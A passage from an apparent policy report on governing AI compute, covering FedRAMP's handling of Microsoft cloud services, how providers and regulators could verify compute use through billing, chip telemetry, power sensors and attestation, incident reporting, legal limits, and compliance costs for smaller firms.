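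Microsoft began offering the enhanced logs without charge after criticism from lawmakers, according to CIO Dive. The board wanted every provider to do the same. It also asked the government to update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews of approved services after serious incidents. FedRAMP has since rewritten its rules, but the government dissolved the board in early 2025. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to restore the board and give it subpoena power, which it never had. Microsoft cooperated fully with the 2023 review, but without that power the board could do little if a company refused to cooperate.

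Public disclosure has improved only partly. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish entries in the public vulnerability database for critical flaws in their clouds, even when customers do not need to act, but the companies still decide which flaws count as critical.

### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

In the second failure, Microsoft did not clearly disclose information it had. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that the company had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervise the foreign engineers' work. The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers did, so they might not have recognized a malicious command.

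Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025 and found no mention of China or foreign engineers. Under the plan, screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". Officials could have asked who those people were and where they worked, but the department's IT agency accepted the plan.

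The outside assessor, Kratos, did not reveal the problem either. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos to assess its compliance, as the rules allow. Microsoft said it had shown the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee claimed that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos strongly denied this and pointed out that an independent body audits its impartiality. Even an impartial assessor may confirm that escorts are present without asking where the engineers are located.

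Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems in July 2025. ProPublica reported that by September the department had banned personnel from adversary countries, required escorts to be technically qualified, and ordered providers to log each command with the identity and country of origin of both the escort and the person escorted. A defense act signed that December wrote the ban on access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into law and required annual briefings to Congress. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* identifies the provision as section 1692.

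The logging rule is the most useful of these changes because the government can check it against what engineers did. The ban still relies on the provider to report truthfully where its staff are. The Pentagon had also ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, but it did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of both in December 2025.

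### A service too widely used to reject

FedRAMP sometimes approved a service even though it knew it lacked important information. In 2020 it began reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for more sensitive government data, and asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. ProPublica found that the reviewers spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting the detail they wanted. A former reviewer said that two outside assessors had privately told FedRAMP they could not get a full picture either. Kratos, one of the two, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

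FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, after the email theft, then restarted it under a new director the following summer. The new team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Microsoft maintains that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams. That complaint has some merit, since a provider can't easily meet an unwritten requirement, but the reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

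Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and this was the decisive problem. The Justice Department adopted it in 2020, and other agencies and defense contractors followed. By 2024, rejecting it would have disrupted all of them, so FedRAMP could no longer credibly threaten to withhold approval.

The new Class A certification could cause the same problem with AI services. A provider can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial security audit, and has 12 months after gaining its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class. This gives young companies a way into the federal market, but agencies may come to depend on a popular AI service during that year. FedRAMP could preserve its leverage by limiting how many agencies may use a Class A service, or what data they may put into it, until the provider completes the fuller review.

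## What a provider or regulator can check

A grantor that sets conditions on access to compute can check some of them by taking its own measurements, but for others it must rely on what the recipient reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

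### Measurement, inspection and trust

| How a grantor can check | What it can check this way | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Number and type of chips, hours of use, power, volume of network traffic | Reveals how much work a machine did, but seldom its purpose |
| Audit or inspection | Customers' identities and owners, locks and guards, login rights, security updates | Covers only what the auditor asks to see, on the day of the visit |
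| The recipient's word | Training data, results of safety tests, incidents that no outsider noticed | The recipient may be mistaken or lying |

Careful drafting can make a duty easier to check. An assessor would struggle to verify a general promise to protect model weights. The Diffusion Rule limited how fast data could leave a server, which an assessor could have measured. But officials may fill a contract with duties that are easy to measure, such as chip counts, and leave out safety tests that matter more.

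Even direct measurement needs someone independent to take the readings. A developer with its own data center has no outside provider to contradict its figures. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower schemes for such firms. They also worry about providers with close financial ties to a developer, as Amazon has to Anthropic, because both companies profit from fast progress and could be tempted to agree on a false report.

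### What a provider can infer from its own records

Heim and colleagues asked whether a provider could answer two questions without reading a customer's code or data: what type of work is the customer running, and how much compute has it used? The researchers interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of others. They concluded that providers already held most of the necessary information:

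- Bills record the type of chip, the number of machines and the hours of use. A customer can give a false name but can hardly change these figures.
- Records for the whole cluster cover power consumption and traffic between machines. Providers use them to find faults.
- Records for each machine can include how busy its chips and memory are. Some providers collect these as well.

A provider trying to infer the type of work would start with the size of the rental. A customer with tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network is much more likely to be training a large model than one with fifty. Large-scale training also keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate and produces regular traffic between machines. It exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot service has to answer users all day. The provider could ask the customer to declare what it plans to run, compare the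 declaration with these patterns, and investigate any mismatch.

The total amount of compute is a matter of multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds.

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the customer's software achieves. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and the software achieves 40 percent of that:

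40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

This is above the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. But the bill shows only the number of chips and the hours, and at 30 percent utilization the same rental would come to about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. A provider can therefore rely on its bills when a customer is far from the threshold, but in a case this close it must also measure how busy the chips were. Power readings are a poor substitute for that measurement. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings only weakly limit how much hidden computing a machine could have done.

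A customer's total computing use is also only an upper limit on how much any single job used. A customer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations might have trained one very large model, or run a dozen experiments and a chatbot.

### Tests of workload classification

Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which software recognized AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that a 5 percent error rate might still be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. No one in the earlier tests was trying to hide anything. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no one had systematically tested these methods against deliberate disguise, but several researchers did so over the following months.

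In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second, they collected readings that the chips already supply to software, such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on the readings, then spent five rounds alternately disguising training runs and improving the classifier. A provider could use this method without seeing a customer's code, training data or model weights, because the readings contain none of them.

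Whoever controls the machine's software could falsify the readings, which is a small problem for a cloud provider checking a tenant but a serious one for a regulator checking the provider. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a sensor around the power cables of an H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 other types of computing, and another 680 of disguised training. Training stands out partly because the chip draws current differently while it updates the model's weights, which it never does during inference.

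Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but recorded the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching the software to recognize training. With this method, the inspector doesn't need to anticipate every way an operator might disguise its work.

A sensor on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so power demand rises and falls regularly.

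| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% when the evader had studied the classifier | Requires readings that the operator cannot falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar AI models | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip |
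| Kimpson | All samples flagged | At least 99.9% of samples flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | One chip; requires a complete and honest recording of the declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day | Simulated power data |

False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these figures, because most customers are not training large models. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would find nearly all 10 but would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four alarms would be false. A provider could reduce false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

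If the rate implied by Kimpson's single false alarm held for 40,000 chips, an inspector would receive about 4,500 false alarms an hour. However, one alarm is too few to establish a rate. A large training run would also affect thousands of chips at once, so an inspector could ignore isolated alarms.

Disguising a training run also makes it slower and more expensive. Methods tested by Gargiulo and Kulp slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. By IFP's figures, using 40,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $111 million, so a similar increase in compute would add roughly $100 million to $300 million, which might deter a company but perhaps not a government.

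Kimpson also found that if the initial recording left out a type of declared work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which revealed the mistake. But if the recording included undeclared training, the monitor could classify later training as normal and raise no alarm, so an inspector could easily miss the failure. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording themselves and test the monitor regularly with known training runs.

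### Adding up compute across providers

Suppose the customer in the earlier example rents 20,000 H100s from each of two providers. Each provider records about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, so neither has anything to report. Together, the machines have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

Someone therefore has to add the totals. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would have providers set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. In this example, if the warning level were half the threshold, both providers would notify the regulator, which could then see that the sum was too high. A lower warning level would catch runs split among more providers but also produce more reports about ordinary customers.

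A regulator can add up a customer's computing use across two providers only if it knows that both accounts belong to that customer, which checks on beneficial owners can help establish. Sending the totals to a regulator would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since competing providers would not have to show each other their customer lists. The combined total would justify only an inquiry, because the customer might have trained two unrelated models.

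Network records could help distinguish these cases, since machines that train one model together must exchange data. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that this traffic is hard to recognize unless providers share information, and that newer training methods need to exchange less data.

Heim and colleagues were fairly confident that few customers could avoid a well-chosen threshold. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to split a training run among more than ten large providers to stay under a threshold set just above today's models. Few providers of that size exist. The argument is sound for a run of 10^27 operations but not for one of 1.2 × 10^26, which two providers can host. It also assumes that secretly training the next model would be pointless unless it were far larger.

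### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation could replace some of this guesswork with a signed statement from the hardware. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a regulator or provider sends a request, the chip uses the key to sign a message identifying itself or the software it is running, and the recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A regulator could then confirm that a genuine chip was running approved monitoring software. This would help with the main weakness of Rahman and Tajdari's method, because a data center's owner could no longer simply invent the readings.

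Confidential computing also uses attestation to protect customers. The processor runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read. A developer could use this to prove to a regulator that it ran a specific safety test and got a specific result, without revealing the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar checks on other properties of a workload. Such checks could let outsiders verify compliance with some duties that now depend on the recipient's word.

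Nvidia's H100 and recent data center processors from AMD and Intel already support confidential computing, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it. But Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated its use for proving facts about AI training or testing. A signed test result also shows only that a certain program ran on a certain model. The regulator would still have to judge whether the test was any good and check that the developer released the same model. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the hardware behind these protections, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not proof.

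Meters built into chips to count operations are further away. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its activity, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, not for resisting tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. He argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell that someone has tried to tamper with them. International nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they seal equipment.

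### Checking where a chip is

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds must have come from a chip within 400 kilometers. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Singapore or Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

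*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia H100s. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several options, including on-site audits, periodic certifications by US-headquartered companies that control the chips, and signed replies to a trusted server. These options offer very different levels of assurance, because a certification still depends on a company's word.

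Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be true, since locating one chip in a demonstration is easier than locating hundreds of thousands in data centers behind different firewalls.

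In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed the bill among three that senators planned to add to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

Location checks would help most against smuggling, but officials would learn little from them about who is using a chip over a network. Megaspeed's planned count of its hardware had the same gap.

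### Why silence about incidents is hard to interpret

Incident reporting is the hardest duty to verify. If a developer reports nothing for a year, the provider or regulator cannot tell whether the developer had no incident, failed to notice one, or concealed one.

A simple calculation shows how little silence can mean. Let *p* be the chance that a serious theft occurs in a year, *d* the chance that the firm detects it, and *r* the chance that it reports a theft it has detected. If the firm reports nothing, the chance that a theft occurred anyway is

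*p*(1 − *dr*) ÷ (1 − *pdr*).

Suppose the chance of a theft during the year (*p*) is 30 percent, the chance that the firm would detect it (*d*) is 50 percent, and the chance that the firm would report a theft it detected (*r*) is 80 percent. A year without a report then lowers the estimated chance that a theft occurred from 30 percent to about 20 percent. If the firm would detect only one theft in ten, the estimate falls only to about 28 percent. These invented numbers illustrate why a grantor should care about detection as much as honesty, since a penalty for concealment makes the firm more likely to report the thefts it detects but no more likely to detect them.

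Detection first requires logs, and they must be kept long enough. The 2023 intrusion into US officials' email lasted at least six weeks, so 30 days of logs would not have covered its beginning. When Microsoft tried to find out how the hackers got its key, it suspected a theft that could have happened two years earlier, but it no longer had the logs that might have confirmed this.

In a 2021 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs readily available for 12 months and in storage for another 18. A grantor could ask AI developers to do the same. It could also require them to keep a copy of the logs with another company, so that an intruder or a dishonest employee could not erase the evidence.

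Outside testing can directly measure how well a developer detects theft. With the developer's permission, a testing team could try to copy a harmless dummy file from the server that holds the model weights. If nobody at the developer notices, its lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none occurred. If the security staff notice but no report reaches the grantor's test contact, the fault lies in the reporting procedure. The staff on duty should not be warned of the tests. The grantor should choose the testers, given the doubts about assessors whom Microsoft paid to examine its own services.

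A regulator depends mostly on employees to learn that managers have decided to keep quiet, because logs and tests won't show it. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A technician at a cloud provider who noticed a theft would have to rely on general employment law. An access condition could fill this gap by requiring the recipient and its contractors to let any worker contact the grantor, and by treating retaliation as a breach.

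Firms need some protection, or their lawyers will advise them to report as little as possible. The US critical-infrastructure reporting act bars regulators from using information obtained solely through its reports to take enforcement action against the firm. This makes it safer for firms to report openly, but it can also protect a firm whose negligence caused the breach. A sensible compromise for an access condition would be to punish late or false reports heavily and give a firm that reports promptly time to fix the problem before it loses access.

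### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A provider can face the same difficulty with its own customers. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said that a review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

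Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages between employees. Because of its privacy commitments, the company did not open the customer's files. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the records supported parts of the reporting. They contained information about the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the services it supplied to the unit.

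Microsoft could tell from its records how much storage the customer used, where it was and which AI services the customer had bought, but not what was in the recordings. Smith credited The Guardian with having sources who had access to information that Microsoft could not see. Microsoft had its own records all along, but acted on them only after journalists explained what to look for.

This dispute was about surveillance, but a provider that rents out a large cluster for AI training is in much the same position. It can find out that a customer used 40,000 chips for three months, but it probably couldn't learn that the customer was training a model to attack power grids without an informant or the customer's permission to inspect the workload.

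### Constitutional limits on looking inside

In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require reports of compute totals but not to force providers to decrypt their customers' data.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government and can also apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no protected privacy in the numbers they dialed, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. Chip-hours and payment details are similar to dialed numbers, since a provider needs them to run its business. Lu considers encrypted training data different because the customer has taken deliberate steps to keep even the provider from reading it.

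The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts have applied that limit to companies. They usually accept a duty to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A duty to judge whether a model could help hackers is easier to challenge, because the answer is partly opinion. Commerce's January 2024 proposal came close to requiring such judgments. Lu argues that an order to write decryption software would go further, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

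Lu's distinction faces several objections:

- A customer who stores data with a cloud provider has handed it to a third party, much as a caller hands over a telephone number. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has recently given more protection to digital records, notably in a 2018 case on the location of mobile phones. But no court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.
- Customers may have consented to searches by accepting the provider's terms of service. Courts disagree about this. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a user had agreed to let Microsoft scan his files, whereas an appeals court had earlier held that an internet provider's terms did not remove the privacy of a customer's email.
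- The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption by itself creates no right to privacy, any more than writing a letter in code does.
- Decryption software performs a task and may express no idea at all. Lu answers that encryption is part of the providers' public commitment to privacy. This is the weakest part of the argument, because many companies advertise the values behind their products, and few courts would let them avoid safety rules for that reason.

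A recipient can agree to a search in advance as a condition of access. A developer that accepts audits of its training data in a federal lease has a much weaker Fourth Amendment claim than one whose cloud provider secretly decrypts its files. But the consent has to be genuine, which is doubtful if the developer has no alternative. The Supreme Court also limits how far the government can make people give up constitutional rights in return for a benefit.

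## Costs for smaller firms and the movement of workloads

Part of the cost of meeting a security condition is the same for firms of any size. A requirement that costs $1 million a year takes 10 percent of revenue at a company with $10 million in annual sales, but 0.01 percent at one with $10 billion. A firm that finds the cost too high can give up access or move its workloads to places, providers or hardware where the condition does not apply (displacement).

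### Why fixed costs exclude small firms

The participation test (*V* − *A* > *C*) can show how large a firm must be before it will accept a condition. Let *F* be the fixed yearly cost of the duties and *R* the firm's revenue. Let *g* be the gain from access as a share of revenue, compared with the firm's best alternative and after any compliance costs that grow with sales. The firm accepts when

*gR* > *F*, or *R* > *F* ÷ *g*.

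If the fixed cost of compliance (*F*) is $1 million and access is worth 5 percent of a firm's revenue (*g*), only firms with more than $20 million in revenue will accept the conditions. Another $500,000 in fixed paperwork costs raises that minimum to $30 million. Firms with less revenue will decline, even if they protect their models well.

Other costs grow with the number of new customers. In its analysis of the January 2024 proposal on customer identification, the Department of Commerce (2024) assumed that a manager would need about two weeks to write the identification program and that each customer check would take 20 minutes on average. At that rate, a web host with 100 new foreign customers a year would spend about 33 hours on checks, less than half the time needed to write the program. A provider with 10,000 would spend more than 3,300 hours, about 40 times as long as writing the program.

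Delay is also a burden, especially for a startup with only a year's cash. FedRAMP (2025) quoted a 2023 complaint from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that reviews often took 12 to 18 months for a new product and 4 to 12 months for a significant change. In an update on its 20x reform, FedRAMP (2025) reported a typical review time of under five weeks and more than 100 approvals in six months. The old and new review times are not directly comparable because the five-week figure excludes the months a provider may spend preparing for the review.

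### What the official estimates include

Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (2016) reported FedRAMP costs that the program's director had gathered from four providers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, collected newer cost estimates in *Cloud Security*. For CMMC, the certification for defense contractors, the Department of Defense (2024) modeled the hours and wages that each type of assessment would require.

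| Duty | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP approval, 2016 | $2.25 million, plus $1 million a year for monitoring | Average of four providers |
| FedRAMP approval, 2020 to 2022 | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Eight providers' own estimates; three were small businesses |
| CMMC Level 1 self-assessment, per year | $5,977 for a small firm; $4,042 for a larger one | Defense Department model |
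| CMMC Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 small; $48,827 larger | Defense Department model |
| CMMC Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $104,670 small; $117,768 larger | Defense Department model |
| Customer-identification proposal, per year | About $10,800 to $93,500 per firm | Commerce's low and high totals, divided by the number of firms in each |

Engineering accounted for $1.1 million, almost half of the average FedRAMP cost in 2016. Outside assessors cost $500,000, documentation $400,000, and reviews and required updates $250,000. The average is based on four providers, three of which sold basic infrastructure, so it may not reflect the costs of a company that sells only a chatbot.

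The newer figures vary partly because they count different things. GAO found that one provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's estimate of $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The $3 million estimate is closer to what approval costs a firm starting from nothing, and would be 30 percent of annual revenue for a company with $10 million in sales.

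Besides paying for approval, most providers in the process that GAO examined needed a federal agency to sponsor them. Four of them, including two small businesses, had difficulty finding a sponsor. Agencies were reluctant because sponsorship cost them money too, with estimates ranging from $12,000 to $706,000 per service.

In the Defense Department's CMMC figures, the simplest assessment costs a small firm more than a large one, because the department assumed that a small firm would hire an outside specialist at $260.28 an hour, while a larger firm would use its own technician at $97.49. For the Level 2 certification, a small firm pays 11 percent less than a larger one. Spread over three years, the certification cost is 1.7 percent of annual revenue for a contractor with sales of $2 million and 0.002 percent for one with sales of $2 billion.

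These estimates assume that the firm passes on its first attempt. At Levels 1 and 2, they also exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, because the department reasoned that contractors should have had them in place no later than 2017. An AI startup that has never held a defense contract would have to pay for those measures too, and they could easily cost more than the assessment.

Small firms won some changes to the Defense Department's CMMC program. After complaints from industry and the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, the department cut the program from five levels to three and let more firms assess themselves. The office later sent the department a letter about the draft rule, according to the office's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024).

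Commerce's figures are the least certain. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in its high estimate have fewer than 500 employees, but Commerce had no data on how many resell cloud services. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the proposal's definition of a provider seemed narrow, while its discussion also covered proxy and domain-name services. The firm thought the wider reading would probably subject smaller companies to the rules. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from i2Coalition, a group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, data centers and similar firms.

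### Smaller AI cloud companies in 2025 and 2026

None of these estimates covers companies that rent out AI chips separately, and there appears to be no public study of what access conditions cost them. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners of AI computing power increased their share in 2024 and 2025. Compliance costs are a poor explanation for this increase, because the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and the Commerce Department never finalized its two 2024 proposals. Access to capital and chips probably mattered much more.

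Megaspeed's growth supports that view, since it suggests that a newcomer with money and a supplier could grow very quickly under the rules of the time. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) dates the cloud business to 2023, although its legal entity is older. Nvidia gave Megaspeed a sought-after endorsement within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

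The November 2026 rule has since made supply the main worry for local cloud companies. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told its partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments. Amazon can serve customers from other sites while it waits, but a Malaysian company with one half-filled data center may have loans to repay and nothing to rent out. The Malaysian company also needs a license for new chips, while an American competitor in the same town does not. A year without deliveries would damage such a company far more than a $100,000 audit bill.

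### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that compliance duties favor large suppliers comes from another industry, the outside services that websites use for advertising, audience measurement and other purposes. Many websites share visitors' data with these suppliers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on May 25, 2018, made that sharing riskier, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

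Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018. Their software visited each site as if it were a user in France and recorded which suppliers' servers the browser contacted. Before enforcement of the GDPR began, it found more than 375,000 links between websites and suppliers.

One week after enforcement began, the number of links had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a measure of concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent from its earlier level. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the rise. The effect was strongest among suppliers that handled personal data and did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused it.

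Johnson and colleagues explain those choices with a model in which each website weighs the revenue from a supplier against the chance of a fine. As the perceived chance rises, websites use fewer suppliers, and those with the lowest costs keep the largest shares. A big supplier may also look legally safer. Regulators fined no one in this market in 2018, and by the end of the year the number of links had returned to its earlier level. In a later version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the overall rise in concentration had also faded by then but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

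Other trends can look like the effect of a law in a before-and-after comparison, so the researchers put most weight on the first weeks. An independent study by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration. The law did not bind websites that served audiences outside the EU, but these sites also cut their connections to suppliers.

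The mechanism applies fairly well to AI computing. A bank that is liable for its cloud provider's failures has reason to choose Microsoft over a two-year-old company, even if the newcomer's security is better. But the effect would differ in size, because an AI developer may need months to change cloud providers, whereas a website can remove an advertising supplier by deleting a few lines of code. The cloud market was also already concentrated, so small providers had less share to lose. The persistence in advertising suggests a trade-off, because customers are more likely to move to the largest suppliers when a grantor enforces its conditions more seriously.

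### Renting in another country

Southeast Asia is the clearest case of a rule causing computing to move across a border. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese companies, which could not import the best US chips, came to dominate the region's rental market for them.

Some companies tried to act before the rule took effect. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report published a week beforehand, cited three people familiar with the matter who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving Nvidia capacity abroad, that other companies had contacted data center operators, and that smaller AI labs were considering the same. This is evidence of intentions, and nobody has published how much capacity the companies secured. It also illustrates a drawback of long consultations, which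 give customers time to sign contracts before a rule applies. Commerce avoided part of that problem by putting the rule into effect before taking comments.

Avoiding rules is only one reason to move computing to the region. Wen reported that American and Chinese technology companies also went there for land, electricity and new customers. Chinese developers also faced a near-ban on buying the chips, which is a much stronger reason to move than a security audit. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on computing and could avoid a duty that costs it $1 million a year by moving abroad. If the foreign provider charges even 3 percent more, the developer pays an extra $1.5 million, which is more than it saves.

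### Switching to a less regulated provider

A customer can also switch to a supplier in the same country that imposes fewer conditions. For example, GAO found that nine of the 24 largest federal agencies reported using cloud services without FedRAMP approval in late 2022, although government policy required it. Some officials said that they needed specialized services or had adopted the services before FedRAMP existed, so they may not have been trying to avoid the security review. But the White House budget office had not monitored compliance adequately, so agencies risked little by not complying.

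The evidence for AI computing is suggestive but inconclusive. Business filings that Reuters reviewed show that an Alibaba subsidiary helped finance Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, AsiaOne reported. The filings do not establish that anyone broke a rule, but a provider that depends on a technology company's money has less reason to examine that company's workloads closely.

The November rule may push some business from small local providers to American companies. American companies can get chips for Malaysia without the new country-based license, so a Malaysian startup that wants to expand may have to leave its local provider for Amazon or Microsoft, even if the local provider has good security.

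### Buying the hardware

A developer that owns its machines has no cloud provider to check its identity or measure its use. At IFP's 2024 figure of $45,000 per chip, a firm could install eight H100s for $360,000 and retrain a modest model on them. Installing 100,000 would cost $4.5 billion and need a lot of power. Rules for cloud providers are therefore easiest to escape for firms that need few machines and for the largest firms, which can afford their own data centers.

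Owning data centers is already common for ordinary commercial reasons. Garcia Herrero puts self-built data centers at 48 percent of live US capacity in June 2026. To reach these owners, a grantor has to attach its terms to the land, the permit, the power or the chips.

Firms can escape even the conditions on chips by smuggling them. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. The defendants have not been convicted. AsiaOne reported that traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips in November because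 they expected tougher enforcement.

### Using non-US chips

A developer that switches to Chinese chips escapes every condition that depends on American hardware, so Washington loses more influence from this kind of move than from any other. It is also the hardest move for the developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had returned to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's for inference. Chinese chipmakers have had more than a year to improve their chips since then.

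Demand in late 2026 suggests that Chinese-made chips were still not a full substitute for Nvidia's. Chinese companies rushed to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if equally good chips had been plentiful at home. AsiaOne cites procurement records showing that a Chinese university that has close ties to the military and is on a US export blacklist bought Nvidia H200s in October.

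Supply is also a limit, because the November rule makes it harder for foundries such as TSMC and Samsung to manufacture advanced chips for Chinese designers, forcing them to rely more on factories in China. But over time, as Egan and Heim warned in 2023, each new restriction on American chips gives Chinese customers another reason to pay for alternatives.

### Training a model across several sites

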